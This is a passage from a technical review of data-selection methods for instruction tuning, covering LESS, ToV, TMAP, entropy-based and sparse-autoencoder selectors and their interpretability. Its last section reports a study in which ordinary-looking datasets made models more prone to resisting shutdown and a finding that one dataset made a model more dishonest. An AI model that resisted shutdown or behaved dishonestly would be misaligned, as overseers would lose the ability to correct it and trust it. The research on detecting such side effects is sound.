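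The rankings of methods changed when the team repeated the experiments with 200,000 examples from Dolci Instruct, the data behind Olmo 3's instruction tuning. RDS+ and the small-model embeddings matched or beat LESS on BBH, coding and school maths. LESS still led on TyDiQA, but no picking rule was consistently best. Example length may partly explain the change, since LESS had chosen shorter examples than the other two representations on the Tulu pool.

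The target model mattered too. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B did better with no tuning than after training on the selected data. Developers should therefore test the untuned model as a baseline.

Using gradients from a small model can greatly reduce the compute needed for this kind of adaptation. Selecting data for Llama-2-7B with two SmolLM models of 135 million parameters matched or beat random selection on all five tasks. Selecting it with Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, did no better than random on several. The survey's "low to medium" rating for small-model selectors is too low for a well-chosen small model with a query set, but size alone is not enough to decide which model to use.

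### Train on Validation: a method without separate gradients

The theory behind LESS uses the dot product of the gradients of a candidate and a query. A dot product is the same in either order, so if a small training step on the candidate lowers the query's loss, an equal step on the query should lower the candidate's loss by about the same amount.

Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2025), in *Train on Validation (ToV)*, use this symmetry to avoid computing a gradient for each candidate:

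1. Train the base model for one pass on 4,096 random examples from the pool.
2. Copy the result and train the copy for one pass on 1,024 examples of the target task, at a tenth of the learning rate.
3. Run both models over the rest of the pool and record how much the loss on each response differs between them.
4. Go back to the model from the first step and continue for four rounds in all, averaging the differences.

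The candidates whose losses change most get the highest scores. Short responses tend to have more extreme scores because their losses are averaged over fewer tokens, so ToV sorts the pool into ten length bands and takes the same number of top scorers from each. In the main experiments, these top scorers fill half the budget and random examples fill the rest. The scores estimate what an example adds to a random set, so they may be less accurate for a set made up only of top scorers.

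ToV runs two models over the pool in each of four rounds, which makes eight forward passes. LESS runs a forward and a backward pass over the pool at each of four checkpoints. By the usual rule of thumb, a backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so ToV's passes take a third less arithmetic in total. ToV also has no gradients to store. But LESS can reuse its stored gradients for a new task, whereas ToV has to train new copies of the model and run them over the pool each time.

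Jain and colleagues tested ToV on Llama-3-8B in five set-ups, repeating each ten times. The pools held 36,864 examples from SlimOrca and two versions of Alpaca, and one of these datasets served as the target. When they selected 8,192 examples, ToV gave a lower test loss than random selection in all five set-ups and than LESS in four. LESS was slightly better when the target was SlimOrca and the pool held only Alpaca data.

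These results are promising, but the experiments measured only loss on the target data, which is a poor guide to test scores. LESS also took its top-scoring examples without length bands or a random half, so some of ToV's lead could come from how the examples were picked. ToV needs far more target examples than LESS, and the experiments don't compare it with simply training on those examples, which someone with 1,024 good ones could do.

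### TMAP: an indicator filter that learns its weights

InstructMining needed 129 fine-tuning runs to set its weights, which is too many to repeat for each new task. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Multi-Indicator Weights for Data Selection*, present TMAP, which searches for weights without any fine-tuning. TMAP gives every example eight scores, including its AlpaGasus grade, IFD, perplexity, response length and number of reasoning steps. It then repeats four steps about 200 times:

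1. Rank the pool by a weighted sum of the scores.
2. Take the top of the ranking and build five prompts, each with three of the chosen examples.
3. Have the target model answer a small validation set with each prompt, and average the accuracy.
4. Use the results so far to choose the next weights to try. This technique is called Bayesian optimisation.

The method then selects training data using the weights that give the best accuracy. Like Nuggets, the search relies on good prompt examples also being good training examples. Song and colleagues tested this by comparing prompting with fine-tuning on 8 to 64 examples, and found similar trends. But they varied the number of examples, not the choice of examples, so the test provides little evidence on whether prompting can identify the better of two subsets.

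The table gives scores on school maths after training on 30% of the benchmark's training set. All three models had already gone through instruction tuning.

| Training data | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 | 79.1 | 72.1 |
| Random 30% | 50.8 | 75.3 | 61.5 |
| TMAP 30% | 55.4 | 79.0 | 66.0 |
| Full set | 58.6 | 75.4 | 64.7 |

TMAP beat random selection for every model here, and also on MuSR (reasoning about stories) and GPQA (hard science questions). But training on its selection beat leaving the model untuned in only five of the nine combinations of model and test. Llama 3 lost six points on school maths after training on TMAP's selection, so leaving it untuned was the best option for that test.

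The learned weights varied widely between models, with the AlpaGasus grade weighted 0.05 for Qwen and 0.97 for Llama 3. But on school maths, much of the benefit didn't depend on tailoring the weights to a model. When Song and colleagues searched for a single set of weights using all three models' results, the shared weights kept between 57% and 85% of the gain over random selection.

TMAP shows that an indicator filter can adapt to a task, but its search took 10 hours on two GPUs, compared with 66 minutes for one epoch of ordinary fine-tuning. The search also required all eight scores for every example.

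### Long reasoning traces

Reasoning models train on long worked solutions, called traces, which may run to thousands of tokens. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning*, argue that averaging a score over a whole trace hides the few points where the model has to choose between different ways forward. Their selector looks for these points using entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens:

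> entropy at a token = −Σⱼ P(j) log P(j)

The sum runs over every token j that could come next. The high-entropy sum (HES) adds up the entropy of the highest-entropy 0.5% of tokens in a trace. A trace of 10,000 tokens contributes 50 values and one of 2,000 contributes 10, so HES favours long traces by design.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on separate pools of about 100,000 examples in maths, science and code.

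| Training data | Maths | Science | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full set | 31.8 | 47.7 | 58.8 |
| Random 20% | 23.9 | 45.9 | 49.1 |
| Longest 20% | 29.1 | 50.8 | 53.8 |
| Highest HES 20% | 31.3 | 52.0 | 54.4 |
| Lowest HES 20% | 11.8 | 31.4 | 35.3 |

HES beat random selection in all three domains, but choosing the longest traces gave 69% of that gain in maths, 81% in science and 89% in code. Longer traces also contain more training tokens, and the experiment didn't control for this. HES seems to measure something besides length. Within roughly the shortest third of the maths traces, training on those with the highest HES gave a score of 15.6, compared with 5.5 for those with the lowest.

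HES doesn't take the target task as an input, so users adapt it by supplying a pool of data from the right domain. It needs little compute because a small model can do the selecting. A model with 0.6 billion parameters chose maths data nearly as well as the 8-billion-parameter target model did (30.2 against 31.3). Li and colleagues expect it to work less well on open-ended writing, where uncertainty is spread more evenly through the text.

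### Other languages

The best evidence for adapting to several languages comes from TyDiQA, whose query set has nine examples, one per language. LESS performed best on TyDiQA with both the Tulu and Dolci pools. In the original LESS experiments, BM25 did no better than random selection on TyDiQA, as one would expect of a method that counts shared words.

Evidence about a single less common language is much weaker. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* tested selection in Greek and found that choosing well-structured reasoning did no better than choosing at random. The structure score gave 40% of the weight to signs of backtracking, 25% to checking, 25% to flowing prose and 10% to length. The chosen examples averaged 0.84 on this score and the random subset 0.59, yet the models trained on the two sets finished within half a point of each other.

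The experiment was too noisy to support the paper's conclusion that data selection does nothing. Three training runs of one configuration, differing only in random seed, scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. With a standard deviation of 4.4 points, a comparison between two single runs has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the experiment couldn't have detected the gain of just over two points that the researchers had predicted.

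Accuracy also did not reflect the main effect of the training, which was a switch to writing traces in Greek. Before tuning, none of Qwen's 1,000 traces for Greek questions were mainly in Greek. After tuning, about 98% were in Greek, and this share hardly changed with the random seed. Someone selecting data for a new language may learn more from measures like this than from small differences in accuracy.

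Tokenisation can also distort selection. Greek takes 2.3 to 2.5 times as many tokens per word as English on the models in this study. In a pool containing both languages, a length filter that counts tokens would therefore favour Greek responses over English ones with the same number of words.

### Medicine and law

S2L beat random selection at summarizing radiology reports, but its small model was trained on the radiology pool, so the result doesn't show that a few medical examples are enough to guide a selector. MMLU-Pro includes questions on health and law, but *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* gives only an overall score. A multiple-choice test is also a poor measure of how well a model drafts a contract or advises a patient.

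Selectors could make serious mistakes in fields such as law. A similarity-based selector would probably match a query about English tenancy law with answers about American tenancy law, and a general-purpose grader might give full marks to advice based on a repealed statute. Someone who knows the field should write the query set and read a sample of what the selector chooses.

### Tuning the selection to the benchmark

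Experiments on targeted selection usually take their query sets from the same benchmarks they report results on. In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, the queries for BBH, school maths and TyDiQA also appear as worked examples in the test prompts, though they aren't test questions.

A user's own query set may be a less accurate guide than a benchmark's. Another theorem in the paper bounds the test loss by a sum that includes the distance from the chosen subset to the query set and the distance from the query set to the real task. Selection can reduce only the first distance. A benchmark's queries closely resemble its test, but a dozen examples written before a product launches may differ a lot from what its users ask. RDS+ lost nearly all its lead over balanced random selection when its queries came from general conversations instead of the benchmarks.

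The risk is more serious for TMAP, which appears to tune its weights on test questions. The paper says that the small validation set is part of a full benchmark, and the untuned models' scores on that benchmark for MuSR and GPQA are identical to those in the main results. About 200 rounds of search could find weights that suit those particular questions. It would be fairer to choose the weights and all other settings on one set of questions and report results on another.

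### Effects on other tasks

Data chosen for one task can make a model worse at others. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* warns of this, but its main experiments test each model only on the task its data was chosen for. In another experiment, the researchers combined all five query sets to choose one subset of the Tulu pool for Llama-3.2-3B. The selection methods compared much as they had on single tasks, so a user can probably target several abilities at once.

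When a user combines query sets, their sizes affect how much data is selected for each task. Round-robin gives every query the same number of picks, so BBH, with 81 of the 184 queries, would get 44% of the subset, while school maths, with 8, would get about 4%. A user who wants equal shares can balance the query sets or pick for each task in turn.

The Greek experiments show that narrow training data can cause side effects that a test of the target task would miss. One early model still reasoned in English when the question was in English, but when a prompt explicitly told it to reason in English, it did so on none of the 1,000 items. Even after the researchers changed the training data so that the reasoning was in the same language as the question, models followed this instruction less than half the time.

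Some apparent losses come from the test format. In one comparison, all 12 tuned models appeared to get worse at commonsense questions, by an average of 3.0 points. On the same questions in a more constrained answer format, they gained 1.7 points on average. Before adding general data to repair a loss like this, a developer should check whether the model can still answer correctly in a different format.

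## Can anyone tell why an example was chosen?

Interpretability in data selection covers three separate questions: whether a person can understand the score, whether the stated reason matches what produced the score, and whether that reason predicts the example's effect on the trained model. The JAIR survey rates interpretability "high" for indicator filters, "moderate" for small-model selectors and "low" for trained selectors and black-box scorers. Its arguments mostly concern the first question.

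The Alpaca pair about primary colours shows how much the reasons differ. The table gives the record each selector might leave if it chose the pair. The figures and the verdict are invented.

| Selector | Kind | Reason for choosing the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Length filter | Indicator | The response has 160 tokens |
| InstructMining | Indicator | A low predicted loss, from a reward score and three ratings |
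| IFD | Trained | The instruction cuts the average loss from 1.6 to 1.4, a ratio of 0.88 |
| LESS | Trained | A cosine of 0.04 with the query gradients for art questions |
| AlpaGasus | Black-box | 4.5 out of 5: "Accurate, but could separate paint from light more clearly" |
| CaR | Small-model | The highest grade in cluster 37 |

### Readable scores and real causes

Anyone can understand a length of 160 tokens. An IFD of 0.88 is also easy to calculate, but both the JAIR survey and *OpenDataArena* (2025), a benchmark of training datasets, misread it. *OpenDataArena* describes IFD as an estimate of how hard it is to write a response that meets every requirement in the instruction, although the formula only scores a response that already exists. A readable formula can also contain a reason that few people would accept. InstructMining's equation, for instance, counts clear writing against an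 example.

A length filter, IFD and LESS each rank examples by a recorded number, so that number is the cause of the choice. A grading model's written explanation is much easier to understand than a cosine similarity, but it may not give the real reason for the grade. AlpaGasus asked for the grade first, so the explanation couldn't have influenced it. Even when a prompt asks for the explanation first, the model might grade a response by its length and write a plausible explanation about its accuracy.

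The experiments on AlpaGasus, DEITA and DS2 tested the models trained on the selected data but didn't check whether the written verdicts caused the grades. A developer could check this by correcting the fault named in a verdict and grading the example again. In the invented case, separating paint from light more clearly should raise the grade. If adding an irrelevant sentence of the same length as the correction raises it just as much, length is the more likely cause.

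The survey's "low" rating for black-box scorers therefore fits the hidden cause of their scores but not their stated reasons, which people can read. Small-model selectors often give no reason at all. CaR's grader returns a number, and "cluster 37" means nothing until someone reads its examples and labels it. The survey mentions saliency analysis, which estimates how much each word affected a score. This might show that the word "yellow" raised the grade, but a person would still have to guess why.

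### Do readable scores predict results?

*OpenDataArena* provides the broadest evidence on whether quality scores predict results. A team at Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B on one dataset at a time and tested the resulting models on 22 benchmarks. The project covers more than 120 datasets and 600 training runs. The team also scored the datasets with LLM judges, trained scoring models and simple measures, rating each instruction alone and with its response. It then calculated the rank correlation between each score and the benchmark results.

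Response length correlated with results at 0.81 in maths, −0.29 in code and 0.40 overall. Another score, the estimated probability that an instruction needs multi-step reasoning, had the opposite pattern, at −0.69 in maths and 0.54 in code. Length is the easiest indicator to understand, but a developer who learned from maths data to prefer long responses would have chosen badly for code.

Scores for the instruction alone were mostly poor predictors of results. Instruction clarity had a correlation of −0.51 with maths results, and instruction complexity had almost no relation to overall results. Judges' ratings of the correctness and completeness of the whole instruction-response pair correlated positively and consistently with results. The team concludes that response quality matters more than prompt quality, which is a problem for selectors such as InsTag that use only the instruction.

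These correlations compare whole datasets, so they may not apply to the examples within one. Suppose an older model wrote short answers for dataset A and a strong reasoning model wrote long solutions for dataset B. Training on B would probably work better, which would make length look useful. But the longest solutions in B might be the ones where the model's reasoning went wrong, in which case a selector that took the longest examples from B would choose the worst.

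Training settings may also inflate the correlation with length, because they differed for datasets with long responses. The team says it kept the settings constant, but its configurations for long reasoning data allowed 32,768 tokens per example instead of 4,096 and, for Qwen2.5, used a learning rate ten times higher. Many of the datasets also share sources, so the number of datasets overstates the amount of independent evidence, and a few contain questions from the benchmarks.

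A score that predicts results for one model may not predict them for the next. The team ranked 23 datasets by their results with Qwen2.5 and again with Qwen3. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.90 in maths, but 0.35 in science, 0.28 in code and −0.32 on general tasks. With only 23 datasets, the last three values could all be due to chance. Even so, a developer has little reason to assume that the best general dataset for one model will be the best for its successor.

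The projected gradients that LESS compares aren't human-readable, but they estimate an effect of training. In controlled tests, gradient distance predicted query loss well and test scores less well.

A developer can partly explain the score by recording which part of the query set produced it. With LESS, the record for the primary-colours pair could show that it best matched art questions. That would be accurate, but the gradients might match because both sets of answers are short lists, rather than because both concern colour.

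### What a sparse autoencoder does

Some researchers have tried to get a readable reason from the model's internal states. At each token, a language model produces a list of perhaps 4,096 numbers, and a single position in this list rarely stands for one idea. *Task-Specific Data Selection for Instruction Tuning via Monosemantic Neuronal Activations* (Ma, Shang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that responds both to academic citations and to HTTP requests, the messages browsers send to websites.

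A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites this list as a much longer one in which nearly every entry is zero. An encoder E produces the long list, and a decoder D tries to rebuild the original from it. Swift and Psounis (2026), in *Follow the Features*, give the usual training loss. With x for the original list, it is

> loss = ‖x − D(E(x))‖² + α Σᵢ |E(x)ᵢ|

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt list. The second, weighted by α, penalises large entries in the long list, which pushes most of them to zero. Other versions keep the K largest entries and set the rest to zero.

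Researchers call each position in the long list a feature, and they hope each feature responds to one recognisable thing. Suppose feature 812 is strongly active on the answer about primary colours, and the other texts that activate it most all name colours. Someone might then label it "colour names", and if a selector chose the pair because of feature 812, the label would give a readable reason for the choice. But training produces no labels. A person or a language model has to propose each one by looking at examples, so a label is a hypothesis that needs testing.

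### Selecting for many features

In the same paper that compared the length filter with Repr Filter, Yang and colleagues introduced two selectors that use sparse features to measure diversity. They trained an autoencoder with 131,072 features on the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Both selectors go through the pool from the longest instruction to the shortest. GreedSelect takes an example if it has at least one feature that no previously chosen example has. SimScale takes an example if it has fewer than 80% of the features found in the examples chosen so far.

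The SimScale rule, as printed, soon stops filtering. Suppose the chosen examples already cover 1,000 features and the next candidate has 300. Even if all 300 are already covered, they make up only 30% of the covered features, so SimScale accepts the candidate. From then on, the selector takes the longest remaining instructions. The code may work differently, but the published rule doesn't support the explanation that SimScale chose an example because its features were new.

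The longest-instruction baseline is therefore the most useful comparison. The table gives Llama-2-13B's strict accuracy on IFEval, counting each instruction separately.

| Selector | Alpaca, 1,000 | Alpaca, 3,000 | Alpaca, 5,000 | WizardLM, 1,000 | WizardLM, 3,000 | WizardLM, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest instructions | 29.38 | 40.41 | 39.09 | 34.53 | 40.17 | 42.45 |
| GreedSelect | 38.61 | 40.89 | 37.41 | 35.97 | 47.36 | 43.29 |
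| SimScale | 34.65 | 40.41 | 41.13 | 38.69 | 40.41 | 44.72 |

GreedSelect beats the baseline by a wide margin in two of six comparisons. The other four differences are under two points, and the baseline is ahead in one of them. On AlpacaEval, GreedSelect's length-controlled win rate was 22.81%, more than twice Repr Filter's, though that comparison left out the longest instructions.

Yang and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.92 between the length of a text and its number of active features. They take this to explain why long examples work well, since long examples contain more to learn. The correlation also means that the number of active features is largely a measure of length. They count the active features but don't explain what any of them mean.

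### Matching a task by its features

MONA, the selector that Ma and colleagues propose, uses features to find examples that resemble a target task. It averages each example's features over its tokens, keeping the 192 strongest at each token, and averages the results for the query set to get a profile of the task. It then compares an example z with the task profile t using a generalised Jaccard similarity:

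> similarity = Σₖ min(zₖ, tₖ) / Σₖ max(zₖ, tₖ)

If an example has values of 0.6, 0 and 0.2 on three features and the task has 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, the similarity is (0.4 + 0 + 0.2)/(0.6 + 0.3 + 0.2), or about 0.55. This score is easier to explain than a gradient because someone can list the features that contributed most. Here, the first feature supplies two-thirds of the overlap.

Ma and colleagues selected 5% of OpenHermes-2.5 for five target tasks and trained Llama-3.1-8B on the selected data. The model averaged 55.8 with MONA, 54.7 with LESS, 54.5 with BM25 and 52.7 with random selection. On the pool from the original LESS experiments, MONA averaged 67.2, against 66.6 for the untuned model and 66.1 for random selection. Across five combinations of model and pool, MONA beat random selection by 1.1 to 6.2 points and BM25 by 0.4 to 1.8. BM25 is a strong alternative to MONA here because it needs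 no model and a readable list of shared words already explains each choice.

The main evidence for MONA's interpretability is a plot of how strongly 100 maths and 100 code examples activate different features. The two groups have clearly different patterns across the features, but overlap much more across the raw neurons. The features can therefore separate maths from code, but developers can usually do that without help, and the plot doesn't show what any one feature represents.

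### Has anyone checked the labels?

Swift and Psounis did look up what their features were supposed to mean. Their selector, Follow the Features, ranks features by how strongly and steadily they are active across a whole dataset:

> importance = (mean activation × length of the feature's decoder vector) / entropy of its nonzero activations

The entropy is lower when the feature's strength varies less. The selector keeps the top four features, adds a random fifth for diversity, and takes the 100 examples that express these five most strongly at their last token. The features came from Gemma 3 12B and a public autoencoder.

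The same four features came top for both datasets, UltraChat and Alpaca. The team looked them up in Neuronpedia, a public database of features.

| Feature | Label in the database | Evidence for the label |
|---|---|---|
| 1198 | Possessive 's | No recorded examples |
| 480 | Numbers after quotes | Most active on spaces before numbers and on the apostrophes in "Let's" and "It's" |
| 329 | None | No recorded examples |
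| 1067 | Quotation marks followed by numbers | No recorded examples |

The evidence did not clearly support any of the four labels. Even if correct, such labels would be strange reasons to choose an answer about primary colours. The formula may partly explain this, because it gives higher scores to features that are active throughout a dataset. Those features are likely to reflect common punctuation and formatting rather than anything that makes one example more useful than another.

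Data selected by Follow the Features worked about as well as data from other selectors. Qwen3-8B, trained on 100 Alpaca examples, had an AlpacaEval win rate of 13.7% with Follow the Features, 12.0% with random selection, 14.8% with S2L and 15.6% with GRAPE. For Llama-3.1-8B on UltraChat, Follow the Features had the highest win rate, but it was only 0.95%, or about three wins on 300 prompts. On a separate set of benchmarks, the Llama model trained on data from Follow the Features scored slightly below the one trained on random examples.

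*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, warns that steering a model's reasoning strategy is not the same as identifying the computation behind it. Similar caution applies to data selection, because a feature can pick out useful training data even if its label is wrong. Better performance after training is therefore not evidence that the label is right.

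### H-MSAE: coverage from coarse to fine

The strongest results for a selector with sparse features come from Cui, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *H-MSAE*. Their selector chooses 50,000 of the 939,000 examples in the Tulu 3 mix, without a query set:

1. Embed each conversation with Qwen3-8B and train an autoencoder that learns 1,024 coarse features, 3,072 finer ones and 12,288 finer still.
2. Link each fine feature to the coarser features that usually accompany it. If 90 of the 100 examples with a fine feature also have a certain coarse one, the link is strong.
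3. Score each candidate by how much it adds to the coverage of all these features, giving more weight to examples with high grades from DEITA's quality scorer.
4. Limit how many examples can come from each of 40 length bands, because the DEITA scorer tends to favour short examples.
5. Draw up to 43 random candidates, add the one with the highest score, and repeat until the budget runs out.

Coverage has diminishing returns. If t is the amount of a feature in the subset, that feature's coverage is roughly t^0.85. The first unit adds 1 to the total and the eleventh adds only about 0.6, so the selector tends to pick examples with features that are still rare in the subset.

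Cui and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately on Qwen3-4B, with three training runs per subset. The score averages results from six tests with checkable answers and three in which a model judges the responses. MIG, a rival selector, has a language model tag every example and spreads its choices over a graph of the tags.

| Selection of 50,000 examples | Average score |
|---|---|
| GreedSelect, rebuilt by the H-MSAE team | 55.74 |
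| Random, with the same length limits | 56.64 |
| MIG | 57.30 |
| H-MSAE with only the finest features | 57.54 |
| DEITA quality grades, with the same length limits | 58.14 |
| H-MSAE with random links between features | 58.48 |
| H-MSAE without links | 58.71 |
| H-MSAE | 58.86 |

H-MSAE beat the length-matched random subset by 2.2 points, which is good evidence that it selects useful data. The quality grades and length limits alone gave a lead of 1.5 points, so most of the gain does not require sparse features. The links add very little. Replacing them with random ones lowered the score by 0.4 points, and removing them lowered it by only 0.15, which is within the variation between training runs.

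The same experiments compared GreedSelect with a random baseline, which the original study did not include. GreedSelect scored about a point lower than the length-matched random subset.

H-MSAE is also faster than tagging. Selection took 7 hours 22 minutes on one GPU, compared with 36 hours 34 minutes for MIG, mostly because MIG needs a language model to write tags for the whole pool. But a person can read those tags, whereas Cui and colleagues call their features "concepts" without labelling them or checking what they mean. If H-MSAE chose the primary-colours pair, the record would show a quality grade and a list of numbered features. The grade would be easier to explain, and for many examples it may also matter more.

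### Side effects that reading the data doesn't reveal

Developers also read training data to check whether it might teach a model something harmful. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works. They built 6,575 small datasets of ordinary-looking instructions and responses. Each dataset made a model more likely to show one of eight behaviours that the data didn't seem to be about, including resisting shutdown, acting distressed and writing as if in the nineteenth century. Other models rated many of the datasets as being as natural as real examples from Tulu 3.

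The team then asked 25 machine learning researchers to read some of the datasets and choose, from the list of eight, a behaviour that each dataset would cause. Excluding the four who failed an attention check left 168 predictions on 64 datasets. In 63% of these, the researcher named a behaviour that the dataset did cause. Random guessing would have been right 50% of the time, because most of the datasets caused several of the eight behaviours. The researchers probably did beat chance, but by far too little for a developer to rely on reading alone.

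The best language model was right in 86% of trials, but this probably overstates how well it understood the data. It named the behaviour that the dataset was built to cause in 57% of trials. In the other trials it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which was a side effect of 67% of the datasets. The researchers named the intended behaviour in 21% of trials, compared with the 12.5% expected from guessing.

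The effects often carried over to other models. Ye and colleagues trained five other models, and 72% of the datasets caused the intended behaviour in all five. The share was 53% for the hardest datasets to predict, which every automated auditor got wrong, compared with 84% for those that the auditors got right.

These datasets are small and synthetic, and the team searched for them, so the numbers don't show how common such effects are in ordinary training data. The effects were often modest, and some did not reappear when the team repeated the training. But side effects do occur in practice. Ye and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a business-skills dataset used to train Claude Opus 4.7 had made the model more dishonest.

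A selector's reasons each concern one example, but these side effects come from training on many examples together. A reviewer could agree with an accurate reason for every choice and still miss the side effects. Selection also changes the mix of data, so training on a subset could cause side effects that training on the full pool wouldn't. Developers therefore need to test the tuned model on questions unrelated to its training data. If they also record the source and score of every chosen example, they can remove a suspect group and retrain to see whether the side effect disappears.
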